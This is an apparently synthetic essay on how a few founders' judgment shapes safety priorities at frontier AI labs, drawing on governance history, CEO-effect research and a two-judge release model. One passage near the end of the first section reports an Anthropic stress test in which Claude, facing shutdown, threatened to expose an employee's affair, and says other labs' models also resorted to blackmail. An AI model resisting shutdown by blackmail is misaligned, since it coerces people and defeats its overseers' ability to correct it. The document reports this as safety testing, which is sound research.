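# How the judgment of a few founders sets safety priorities in AI organizations

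## What concentrated founder judgment is and how to trace its influence

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Neither they nor the nonprofits that study the dangers of AI can work on every danger at once. A lab might assign a large team to the risk that its model helps somebody make a biological weapon, and hardly anyone to the model's effect on the job market. Whose judgment is it when an AI organization treats one danger as urgent and another as minor?

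An obvious possible source of an AI organization's safety priorities is its founder, or two or three founders together, since in many cases the people who started the organization also hired its staff and still run it. Some founders find this troubling. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in November 2025 that he was uncomfortable with decisions about AI "being made by a few companies, by a few people" (Rogelberg, 2026). A few months later he told a podcast host that the power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, voiced a similar worry in August 2026, in TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. These remarks are decent evidence that founders have the power to set priorities, but they don't show whether any given priority came from them.

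Concentrated founder judgment is a state of affairs in which one founder, or a few, can settle an organization's priorities without needing others to agree. It concerns what founders can do, so it may exist where they never overrule anyone, and founders who have it may of course be right. An organization's priorities can also match its founder's opinions without it, simply because everyone who joined already agreed. (Management researchers have a broader claim, upper echelons theory, that organizations partly reflect the experience, values and personalities of their top managers.)

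### Where safety priorities show

An organization's safety priorities are the risks it chooses to study, guard against, and devote money and staff to. Outsiders have to infer these priorities from traces, some of which take much less effort to produce than others.

Founding documents take little effort to write, but they record a founder's views at a known date. In June 2015, half a year before OpenAI opened, Altman proposed to Elon Musk that a foundation should own the technology and that five people, including the two of them, should decide what counted as using it for the good of the world. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes that email and a December 2015 interview in which Altman divided the dangers of AI into those already possible, such as systems that guide missiles or break into bank accounts, and a "sentient evil entity" too far off to discuss usefully.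 Founders rarely rank dangers this plainly, but the ranking is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI then worked on.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Because a framework lists dangers by name, a reader can see what is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these policies on many criteria, including a strong "tone from the top". One company got 25% for tone because its policy had a few sentences about benefits and catastrophic risks. It got zero for oversight by any body other than its board because the policy mentioned none. These grades depend on what a company writes down as well as what its leaders believe, so an executive who cares a great deal but writes little down will score badly.

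Budgets and headcount are better evidence, when outsiders can get them. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that about 60 research teams at Anthropic, a company of more than 2,000 people, were working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. Logan Graham, who leads the team that attacks each new model to learn what harm it could do, said they look especially hard at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But because the total combines work on weapons with work on unemployment, it is little help in telling which has higher priority.

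Release decisions are the trace of founder judgment that involves the largest sacrifice, because a lab that holds back a finished model gives up revenue and lets its rivals catch up. Altman's November 2015 plan would have required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. A refusal under that rule would be strong evidence of a safety priority, but the rule alone is no stronger evidence than other founding documents.

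### What gives a leader the power to decide

Formal control is power that comes from votes, board seats or ownership. Fan and Nguyen explain that founders of ordinary startups lose it gradually. Venture capital firms buy preferred shares, which carry special rights, and ask for seats on the board, which hires and fires senior managers and approves the budget. They mention NetScaler, whose founder ended up with 3% of the company while a single investor held 60%. OpenAI, by contrast, began as a nonprofit without shareholders, and its first board consisted of Altman and Musk. Fan and Nguyen argue that giving so few people so much say over safety should have raised concerns from the start, especially since both men were busy and had little experience governing nonprofits.

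Informal authority is power that rests on reputation, loyalty, expertise or the threat to leave. It is harder to see than formal control because no document records it, and it can outweigh that control. For example, nearly 670 of OpenAI's about 700 employees threatened to resign in November 2023 after the board fired Altman.

A founder can influence an organization by voting as an owner or, without any votes, by withholding donations. According to OpenAI, as Fortune (2024) reported, Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, so at most a third came from him. (Fan and Nguyen put his contribution at $50 million.) That share was enough to give him leverage. In an exchange reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Musk wrote during a September 2017 dispute over control that he would no longer fund OpenAI until his co-founders made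 a firm commitment to stay. In another email, now among the trial exhibits in The Tech Emails Files, he told Altman that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", presumably as judged by him.

Technical reputation matters because good researchers are scarce and can choose whom to work for. Before he founded Anthropic, Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The president of the Council on Foreign Relations cited this record when introducing him to an audience. Hiring then extends a founder's influence. Fan and Nguyen note that several researchers turned down offers worth several times their OpenAI pay, and a leader will seldom need to overrule employees on the mission if they joined because of it. A leader can also regularly remind staff of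 the mission. Amodei gathers Anthropic's staff twice a month for talks called Dario Vision Quests.

How long informal authority lasts is disputed. In the 2017 quarrel, Musk had apparently told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people can do), the company would matter more than any individual and a resignation would no longer frighten anyone. If that is right, formal control through votes and shares matters more as a lab succeeds, and a founder who agrees to share it early gives up more than it seems.

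Asking leaders how powerful they feel reveals little about how much power they have. Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, sent questionnaires to twelve decision makers about formal and informal means of influence, and found that people with less power reported feeling about as empowered as those with more. With so few respondents, including a senator and a rabbi, the finding is suggestive at best.

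### How the organizations descend from one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded the oldest of these organizations, the Singularity Institute, in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people but later came to fear it.

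Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), all three had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. Musk invested later, after Hassabis told him that a colony on Mars would be no refuge if superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Google bought the company in 2014, and Musk lost what influence he had.

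OpenAI followed in December 2015, partly as an answer to DeepMind. Metz and colleagues write that Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at a party that July over whether AI would destroy humanity, and that a dinner with Altman a few weeks later led to the new lab. But the emails show that Altman had written to Musk on 25 May, two months before the party, that somebody other than Google should build AI first, and Musk had replied that it was probably worth a conversation. So the quarrel may explain why Musk committed himself, but not where the idea came from. Hagey points further back, to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress.

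Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and other researchers, unhappy with the commercial direction of a deal with Microsoft, had asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left when they failed. The founders give a milder account, saying they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. Accounts also differ on the size of the group. CBS News reports that Amodei left with six others, including his sister Daniela, while Metz and colleagues describe a founding group of about 15 engineers and scientists. Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 after his co-founders resisted his plan to take control of it, and he started xAI in 2023. Meta's origins are separate from those of these companies, although its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, bid for DeepMind.

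This ancestry means that the labs are not independent of one another. Their founders read the same arguments, knew the same people and in several cases worked in the same building. People with shared training, friends and sources tend to make the same mistakes, a tendency called correlated judgment. They also tend to share correct views.

### Tracing a priority to a person

The claim that a priority came from a leader is causal, so it needs more evidence than a resemblance between the leader's views and the organization's actions. Three questions help to test it.

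One question is whether the leader held the view before the organization adopted it. Dated documents are much better evidence of this than recollections. Legg (2023) began *System Two Safety*, a talk in December 2023, by saying he had been thinking about AGI safety for about 20 years. If so, his concern is older than DeepMind. But he was looking back, at a time when a long record of concern reflected well on him. The title of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is firmer evidence of an early interest in the subject, though not of a view about its dangers. Even a well-documented early view proves only that the leader could have been the source, since many colleagues may have held it too.

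A more telling test is whether the priority changed when the leader changed their mind, left or lost an argument while outside conditions stayed much the same. That last condition is hard to meet because leaders seldom leave in quiet times. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control to become Alphabet's chief scientist. But Hassabis stayed on as chair of the lab, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in the same upheaval with several top researchers. If Google DeepMind's priorities now shift, nobody will be able to say with much confidence that the shift happened because Hassabis stepped back.

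The last check is whether rivals under other leaders did the same thing anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites safety frameworks from Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft, the South Korean company NAVER and G42 of Abu Dhabi, so by 2025 having a framework was not evidence of any particular founder's convictions. Having a team that attacks the lab's own models is not evidence either, since most major AI companies have one. A founder might still explain why one lab moved early, or why its framework covers a danger that the others omit. When rivals do take the same step, circumstances might have forced it on all of them, or the others might have copied a lab whose founder chose it freely. If the labs' leaders once worked at the same organization, they may also have brought the same opinion with them.

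Public statements are not enough for this test, because they may be marketing. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks of AI to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Amodei has also said that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused him of thinking that only he can build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the industry. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he called that an "outrageous lie" and traced his urgency about AI to his father's death. Sincere concern and self-interest could both produce the same warnings. Amodei replied to CBS News that some of his claims can be verified now and others will depend on the future, which is a fair answer about the risks but does not help establish his motives.

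Statements may also come after the decision they are supposed to explain. Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked with Altman for nearly two years, wrote to him in 2017 that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed and that they found it hard to understand what was driving him. People who only read his interviews are unlikely to understand his motives better. Private emails avoid only some of these problems. When Altman described OpenAI's mission to Musk in 2015, he was seeking Musk's backing, and the emails that surface in a lawsuit are the ones that somebody found useful to produce.

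A choice is stronger evidence of what founders value when they give something up to make it. When DeepMind was for sale, its founders insisted on a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. According to Metz and colleagues, Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google. They may have had other reasons to prefer Google, but turning down the bigger payout suggests that they were serious about the conditions.

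### The rival explanations

Leaders themselves cite competition as the explanation. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower progress on the most powerful models, but proposed limits that depend on the whole industry moving together. Altman similarly argued in a May 2015 email that AI was going to happen anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Competition is a good explanation for labs' speed and for what they fail to do, but a weaker one for why a lab that does spend money on safety spends it on one danger and not another.

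Investors can change an organization even when the people inside it keep the same views. According to Fan and Nguyen, OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 was contingent on a new governance structure. They also show that some investors back several competing labs, so those labs share investor pressure as well as common origins. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's investors expect a return, and that this expectation will increasingly compete with the company's mission.

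US law has so far left the leaders of AI companies considerable discretion. CBS News noted in 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticizes the arrangement for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. When rules are this loose, a lab's choices are more likely to reflect an individual's judgment, though not necessarily a founder's.

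A chief executive who announces a new priority may be conceding a point that employees have pressed for months. Researchers arrive with their own convictions, and Umoh describes how they can act on them using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice", which is staying to argue, and "exit", which is leaving.

Finally, tests of the models may produce results that no lab could ignore, whoever founded it. In a stress test at Anthropic, the company's model Claude had control of a fictional firm's email account, discovered that an employee was about to shut it down, and threatened to expose his affair. Anthropic reported that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail. But someone had to decide to run the test, and Graham's team runs as many "weird experiments" as it can because Anthropic had already decided that a model acting on its own was worth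 worrying about. People find evidence about a danger mostly where they look for it, so the date a lab set up a team can matter as much as the date of the team's findings.

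## What management research has measured about leaders' influence

Since the early 1970s, management researchers have tried to measure how much it matters who runs a company. They have hardly studied AI companies or safety, so their results don't apply directly to frontier labs. But they have had to separate what a leader did from what anyone else would have done in the same job at the same time, and anyone making a claim about a founder's influence faces the same difficulty.

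Many management researchers used to doubt that leaders mattered much. TheoryHub's *Upper Echelons Theory*, a review by Georgios Bekos and Simos Chari, describes the older view that organizations change too slowly, and their surroundings constrain them too tightly, for managers to affect them much. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, argued instead that top managers' backgrounds partly predict an organization's choices and performance.

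### How a leader's outlook becomes an organization's choice

Upper echelons theory starts from the premise that a strategic situation contains far more information than executives can take in, so they rely on what they already know and care about. According to TheoryHub, this happens in three steps before any choice. First, executives' experience and values determine where they direct their attention, which limits their field of vision. Second, they perceive selectively, analyzing only some of what is in that field. Third, they interpret what they have noticed. They base their choice on what remains after these steps, and their values also affect how they rank the options.

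The head of a lab who trained as a biologist might follow news about pathogens closely and never open a report on the job market. Of the test results that reach her, she might remember only the two about viruses. Another executive who read the same two results might conclude that the tests were badly designed. The first step, what a leader pays attention to, is probably the most important for safety priorities. If a leader never looks at a danger, nobody debates it or formally rejects it, and the minutes contain no record of it.

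In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos built an economic model in which managers decide what to attend to. In the model, managers in complex environments allocate their scarce attention in a way that amplifies small initial differences in expertise, so their companies end up behaving very differently. In simpler environments, the allocation of attention dampens those differences. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement, but frontier AI is surely a complex environment.

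The theory's weak point is how researchers test it. Chief executives seldom take psychological tests, so most studies use age, education and career history as proxies for beliefs and values. But two founders who both studied physics may disagree entirely about AI. Researchers have better evidence of what AI founders believe, because these founders write essays and give interviews about what they fear.

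Hambrick and Mason also expected the whole top team to predict an organization's behavior better than the chief executive alone. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers. The other managers affected firm performance less than the chief executive did, but new managers appointed by the chief executive had a large effect. So part of the team's apparent influence may come from the chief executive's choice of managers.

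### When leaders have room to choose

In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added the idea of managerial discretion, or how much room an organization's circumstances leave its leaders to choose. They traced it to the industry, the organization and the manager, who may or may not notice the available options. Where discretion is low, a leader's personality should make little difference. As evidence, TheoryHub cites findings that top teams' characteristics influenced strategic change more in the computer industry than in natural gas, and that chief executives' characteristics affected performance more in the United States than in Japan.

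By most of these measures, leaders of a young AI company have a lot of discretion. The industry is growing fast, with few laws specific to it and no settled way of doing things. Overwork further increases a leader's personal influence, because executives under pressure take more mental shortcuts and fall back on experience. But leaders' discretion is limited because AI companies depend on whoever pays for the enormous amounts of computing power they need, and because rivals release new models every few months.

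Discretion can therefore vary between decisions in the same company. Competition limits a lab's pace more than its choice of which dangers to study, so leaders' personal views should show more clearly in that choice. But a leader with discretion may still change nothing. As Hambrick and Finkelstein wrote, "Discretion allows change and variations but does not ensure it" (quoted in Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2021, *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*).

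### How researchers estimate the "CEO effect"

The "CEO effect" is the share of the differences in some outcome, usually profitability, that goes with differences in who was chief executive. Researchers collect results for many companies over many years and treat each company's result in each year as a sum:

result = overall average + year + industry + company + chief executive + residual

The year term captures booms and recessions. The industry term captures differences in profitability between industries, and the company term captures differences between companies. The chief executive term is the average difference between results during one person's tenure and what those three terms would predict. The residual is whatever remains.

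In the most common version, researchers add the terms one at a time, in that order, and record how much more of the total variance they can explain at each step:

CEO effect = R² with all four sets of terms − R² with year, industry and company only

R² is the share of variance that a model explains. The share attributed to chief executives depends heavily on the order in which variables are entered. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017), it rose from 18.0% when chief executives were entered last to 52.8% when they were entered first. A company's lasting strengths overlap with the people who ran it, and entering chief executives last credits that overlap to the company.

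Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor introduced the method in 1972, using data on 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. Leaders accounted for 14.5% of the variance in return on sales (profit divided by revenue). They accounted for more in industries that grow fast or advertise heavily, as the idea of discretion would later predict. Many readers took the study as evidence that leaders hardly matter, but Thomas (1988) argued that it had shown the opposite, and supported this with data on large British retailers.

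Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, used a much larger sample: 1,015 American companies in 30 industries, with 2,732 chief executives, between 1950 and 2009. For return on sales, the step-by-step method gave these shares of the variance:

| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
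| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The chief executives' share quadrupled while the industry's share nearly vanished. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that shareholders began to demand bolder moves, competition sped up and executives had more strategies to choose from. These conditions seem to fit the AI industry too. But the unexplained share grew even more than the chief executives' did, and the estimates are rough because they vary so much between samples. For roughly the same postwar years, using the same measure of profit and the same technique, Lieberson and O'Connor put the leaders' share at 14.5%, while Quigley and Hambrick put it at 4.1%. Part of the gap may exist because Lieberson and O'Connor counted a new leader whenever either the president or the chairman changed.

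A CEO effect of 16% means that differences between chief executives account for 16% of the variation in profits, not that chief executives produce 16% of the profits. If the heads of all the frontier labs made biological weapons their top safety priority, the measured effect of that choice would be zero, even if each could have chosen otherwise. The method also needs at least two chief executives per company to separate the person's effect from the firm's, so researchers usually drop companies that have had only one. They would have to drop Anthropic, which Dario Amodei has led from the start.

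Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, avoided part of this problem by following people who changed jobs. They found slightly over 500 top managers who had worked at two or more large American companies, for at least three years at each. The sample covered about 600 companies. If a manager borrows heavily at one company and then at the next, the habit probably belongs to the manager. Adding the managers' identities to models that already accounted for the company raised the explained variance by more than four percentage points on average. The managers mattered most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, interest coverage and cost-cutting.

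Bertrand and Schoar point out that this result has two possible explanations. Managers may impose their style on a company, or a board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expanding, in which case the board set the priority and the new manager carried it out. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) describes a test to distinguish the two, using changes of chief executive that had outside causes, in a panel of 8,615 companies. In the version published in 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce reported no unusually large shifts in company policy after these changes, but they did find such shifts when the board had forced the change. This is fairly strong evidence for the second explanation, at least for ordinary financial policies.

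In *Revisiting managerial “style”*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's study and found generally weaker effects. When they shuffled the data so that managers' spells at companies were random, the results were about as strong as those from the real careers, which raises doubt about whether the method detects managers' influence at all. The method also relies on managers who change companies. Founders rarely do, so researchers could learn little about them this way even if the method worked perfectly.

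### Could it be luck?

Markus Fitza made a similar objection to the whole CEO effect in 2014. According to Carrier Management (2015), he used data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012 and first found a CEO effect of 17.7%, in line with earlier work. He then replaced every profit figure with a random number and ran the same analysis a hundred times. Chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, yet the analysis still attributed an average of 13.3% of the variance to them. Fitza subtracted the upper end of his confidence interval, 13.8%, and concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variance clearly reflected more than chance.

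This happens because most chief executives in such samples serve about five years, and the average of five random numbers is seldom exactly zero. Some executives therefore look good and others bad by chance, and the method can't distinguish this chance variation from skill. The size of the error is predictable, because in pure noise each extra quantity that a model is free to fit explains, on average, one part in *N* of the variance, where *N* is the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin, who repeated Fitza's test, had 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. Once each company has its own average, the chief executives add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 free quantities. The predicted error is therefore 2,228 divided by 20,348, or 10.9% of the variance, and their simulations gave 11.0%.

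Quigley and Graffin replied that a standard correction, adjusted R², already deals with this by penalizing a model for each quantity it fits. With the correction, the CEO effect was 0.0% in the random data and 13.0% in the real data. They argued that Fitza had subtracted too much because his simulation treated all variation in profits as noise, when only part of it is. They also used multilevel modeling, which accounts for the grouping of chief executives within companies and companies within industries, and found an effect of 0.1% in the random data and 21.8% in the real data.

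This rules out the statistical artifact but not luck. A new chief executive may inherit a hit product, or a lawsuit over events years earlier, and the consequences can last for most of a tenure. Quigley and Graffin concede this, citing Mary Barra, who inherited General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches. They answer that luck could equally well hide a distinctive leader and that such events should cancel out over many chief executives. That last claim seems wrong because the CEO effect is a variance, and independent luck increases a variance rather than cancelling out as it would in an average.

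Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, pressed the same objection. His first simulation unrealistically treated each year's luck as independent of the last. He argued that, with more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the technique. The dispute over profits remains open, and the evidence probably doesn't justify a single estimate of how much leaders affect them.

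### Social responsibility, the closest thing to safety that anyone has measured

Luck is less of a problem when the outcome studied is a decision, such as setting up a human rights program, because companies don't make such decisions by accident, as they may make money. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) made this argument in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* for studying corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary efforts beyond what the law requires that benefit people other than the owners. Corporate social responsibility is a much better match for safety priorities than return on sales. Their main sample had 1,199 chief executives at 819 American companies between 1993 and 2015, with scores from an agency that rates companies' conduct.

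They attributed 29.8% of the variance in those scores to chief executives and 33.8% to the condition of the company before each one took over. Industry and year explained about 4% each. Using a second ratings database, they attributed 30.3% to chief executives. The chief executives' share was larger where leaders should have more discretion. It was 32.7% in industries that allow more discretion and 27.0% in those that allow less, and 32.9% in companies with more money to spare and 27.0% in those with less.

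But the 30% depends heavily on the method. Wernicke and colleagues describe a company whose three successive chief executives score 5, 10 and 12. The usual method compares the second with the average of all three, 9, which gives a difference of 1. Their preferred method compares the second with the first, which gives a difference of 5. This seems fairer for judging what a new leader changed, but the result also includes any drift during the leader's tenure that the controls miss. The effect was 12.7% with the step-by-step method and 22.3% with multilevel modeling. It fell to 6.8% when they counted only what stayed the same as an executive moved between companies, though that estimate is based on just 48 people.

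To check whether boards had chosen a new chief executive and a new social policy together, they looked at 359 changes of leadership that followed a death, an illness or an ordinary retirement. The effect was 26.9%, not much below the full figure. So chief executives may have a personal influence on social policy even if, as Fee and his colleagues found, they have little on finance. But chief executives explained less of the variance in irresponsible conduct than in good works, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that a conscientious leader will prevent harm.

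In 2013, M. K. Chin, Donald Hambrick and Linda Treviño studied the political beliefs of 249 chief executives, measured by the donations they had made before taking the job. Companies whose leaders had given to Democrats improved their social responsibility scores more than those whose leaders had given to Republicans, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power relative to other executives. Liberal leaders also kept up these efforts when profits were poor. The donations came before the changes in scores, so the changes can't have caused the donations. The study can't rule out that boards of companies about to change direction prefer liberals, although the researchers looked for such selection and found no sign of it.

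Ratings of social responsibility are an imperfect proxy for attention to AI safety. A company can raise its score through charity and recycling as well as restraint, or by publishing more policies. The samples also consist almost entirely of large listed companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both grew as private companies. The evidence on private companies suggests that their leaders have more influence. Quigley and colleagues compared 1,501 private with 178 listed companies in Sweden and found CEO effects on profitability of 23.8% in the private companies and 16.6% in the listed ones. When they matched companies by industry, size and profitability, the gap widened to 27.6% against 16.4%. Private owners can sometimes restrain a chief executive more easily than scattered shareholders can, but this check is absent when the chief executive is the main owner.

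### What founders leave behind, and what their power does to results

A founder can influence an organization long after giving up control. Organizational researchers call this imprinting. An organization takes on features from its surroundings and its founders' choices during a short formative period, and keeps them after circumstances change. Arthur Stinchcombe observed in 1965 that organizations founded in the same period still resembled one another decades later.

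The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is the best-known test of leaders' influence in startups. From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked founders how they had first thought about keeping employees attached to the company, selecting them and coordinating their work. The answers fell into a handful of models. Some founders wanted to hire stars, some wanted a family-like commitment and others wanted formal rules or direct personal control. Companies that began with formal rules had more managers and administrators years later than companies that began with commitment. When leaders changed the model, more employees quit, especially those who had been there longest.

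Imprinting makes a leader's departure harder to interpret. If a priority outlasts the leader, the leader may have had no influence on it, or may have hired people and set up routines that sustain it. The Stanford study covered employment models rather than safety priorities, but a safety team that a founder staffed in the first year could easily persist in the same way.

While founders are still in charge, their power seems to make results more extreme. In a 2005 paper, Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira studied large American companies in the 1990s. They counted chief executives as powerful if they had founded the company, were also its chairman and president, or were the only insider on the board. Stock returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, which were among both the best and the worst performers. This is probably because groups that must agree tend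 to compromise, while one person can act on an unusual opinion. The variation may be fine for an investor with many holdings, since gains at some companies offset losses at others, but it is more worrying for safety because excellent judgment at one lab doesn't undo a catastrophe at another.

Noam Wasserman's research suggests that founder control also reduces a company's value. In a 2017 study of 6,130 American startups, he found that those whose founders still controlled the board or served as chief executive were less valuable. Each additional level of control was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. Wasserman argues that founders need money, skills and contacts from people who ask for a share of control in return, so founders who refuse to share control attract fewer resources. The causal direction is uncertain, since promising startups may attract investors strong enough to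 demand board seats. A founder might also accept a lower valuation to protect a safety commitment, and Wasserman's data can't distinguish that founder from one who merely likes being in charge.

### Power, advice and silence

Experiments suggest that power can worsen a leader's decisions through its effects on the leader and on the people nearby. Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison, Naomi Rothman and Jack Soll published four studies of the effect on leaders in 2011. In a survey, coworkers rated professionals who reported having more power as less inclined to take advice. In later studies, people made estimates, saw someone else's estimate and could then revise their own. Those who felt powerful, or whom the researchers had made to feel powerful, revised less, apparently because they were more confident. In the last study, their final answers were also less accurate.

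Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick studied the second mechanism in 2013. They gave teams problems to solve and made some of the leaders feel powerful beforehand. Those leaders talked more, the other members shared less, and the teams did worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, which suggests that the members were deferring to the role. These effects largely disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that everyone on the team had something to contribute. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The finding fits what See and her colleagues saw, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

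Both sets of experiments made people feel powerful for perhaps an hour. No laboratory can reproduce the experience of running a company for ten years and being right about things that others dismissed. A founder with that history may have good reason to discount advice. But the second mechanism doesn't depend on how good the founder's judgment is, because when staff keep quiet, even a founder willing to change course doesn't hear their objections.

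### One judge or two

In 1986, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out a simple model of how many people should have to agree before an organization acts. Suppose one judge approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and a second judge is equally able and makes mistakes independently. If both must agree, they approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, it is turned down only when both reject it, so they approve 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of good projects and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of bad ones.

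Now suppose that the projects are AI models awaiting release, and that of every 100 models 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous:

| Who must approve | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 72 of 90 | 3 of 10 |
| Both judges | 57.6 of 90 | 0.9 of 10 |
| Either judge | 86.4 of 90 | 5.1 of 10 |

Requiring both signatures instead of one blocks 14.4 more safe releases and 2.1 more dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about seven times as much harm as a safe release does good. Otherwise, the lab would do better to let either judge approve. The single judge's results lie exactly halfway between those of the other two arrangements, so leaving the decision to one person is never best here, unless adding a second judge takes too much time or money.

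Defenders of strong founders will object, fairly, that the judges aren't equally able. Suppose the founder approves 95% of safe models and only 5% of dangerous ones, while the second judge's rates stay the same. Requiring both to approve would then block 17.1 more safe releases but only 0.35 more dangerous ones, so to justify it, the harm from a dangerous release would have to be about 49 times the benefit of a safe one. A faulty chatbot wouldn't do that much harm, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic might well, and in that case even an exceptional founder should want the second judge's approval.

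The second judge also has to be independent. If a board member copies the founder half the time and thinks independently the other half, the pair approve 19.5% of dangerous models, more than twice the 9% that two independent judges would. When a founder chooses the board, or its members keep quiet in the founder's presence, two approvals may reflect little more than one person's judgment. One lab's veto also doesn't bind its rivals. If five labs each have a similar dangerous model and each relies on one judge, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, assuming the judges' mistakes are independent.

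The same arithmetic supports a different rule for deciding which dangers to study, because missing a real danger may do far more harm than spending a few months on an imaginary one. Two judges would start 64% of the worthwhile projects if both had to agree, and 96% if either could approve a project alone. A lab can therefore have good reason to require approval from several people before it releases a model, but from only one before someone starts studying a new risk.

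## OpenAI: founders who feared one person's control, and a board that could not remove its chief executive

OpenAI's founders agreed early on that no single person should decide what happens to AGI. They gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss the chief executive, which meant the board could check the chief executive's judgment. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

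### Fear of the machines, and of whoever owned them

Two of the founders warned about AI in public before OpenAI existed. Musk tweeted in 2014 that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In private, the founders worried at least as much about who would own such machines as about the machines themselves.

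*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is an online compilation of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed a foundation and a group of five who would decide how to use the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He also wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and that AI should serve "individual empowerment", in what he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk agreed to all of it, and neither man mentioned the conflict between a distributed future and giving five people the power to decide what is good for the world.

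Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind. In a February 2016 email exchange with Greg Brockman about salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, in reply to a journalist's question, he said that he and the others had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI. The salary email is better evidence of his fear because he was not writing for the public.

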